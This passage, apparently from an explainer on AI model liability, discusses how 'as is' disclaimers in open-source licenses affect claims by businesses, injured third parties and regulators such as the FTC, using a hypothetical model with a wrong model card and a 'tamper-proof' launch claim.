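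Most open-source licenses also contain a disclaimer saying that the developer supplies the model "as is", promises nothing about its quality and accepts no liability for damage. A disclaimer may defeat many legal claims against the developer by a business that downloads the model. If Plover 30B came with one, the tutor company could have trouble recovering its losses, even though the card was wrong.

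A disclaimer has much less effect on anyone else. The injured pupils never accepted the license, so it does not normally limit their claims, and the Product Liability Directive bars manufacturers from using a contract to exclude liability to injured people. A private license also cannot stop the FTC or California's attorney general from acting against a misleading statement. Most legal systems do not let a party exclude liability for its own fraud. Apache 2.0 makes an exception where the law requires liability, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples.

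The FTC has long held that fine print does not cure a false impression created by the main claim. If a developer calls a model "tamper-proof" in the launch post but writes "no warranties" in the license, a customer who has read the strong promise would have to find its withdrawal in a separate document. The developer could avoid the problem by removing "tamper-proof" from the post.
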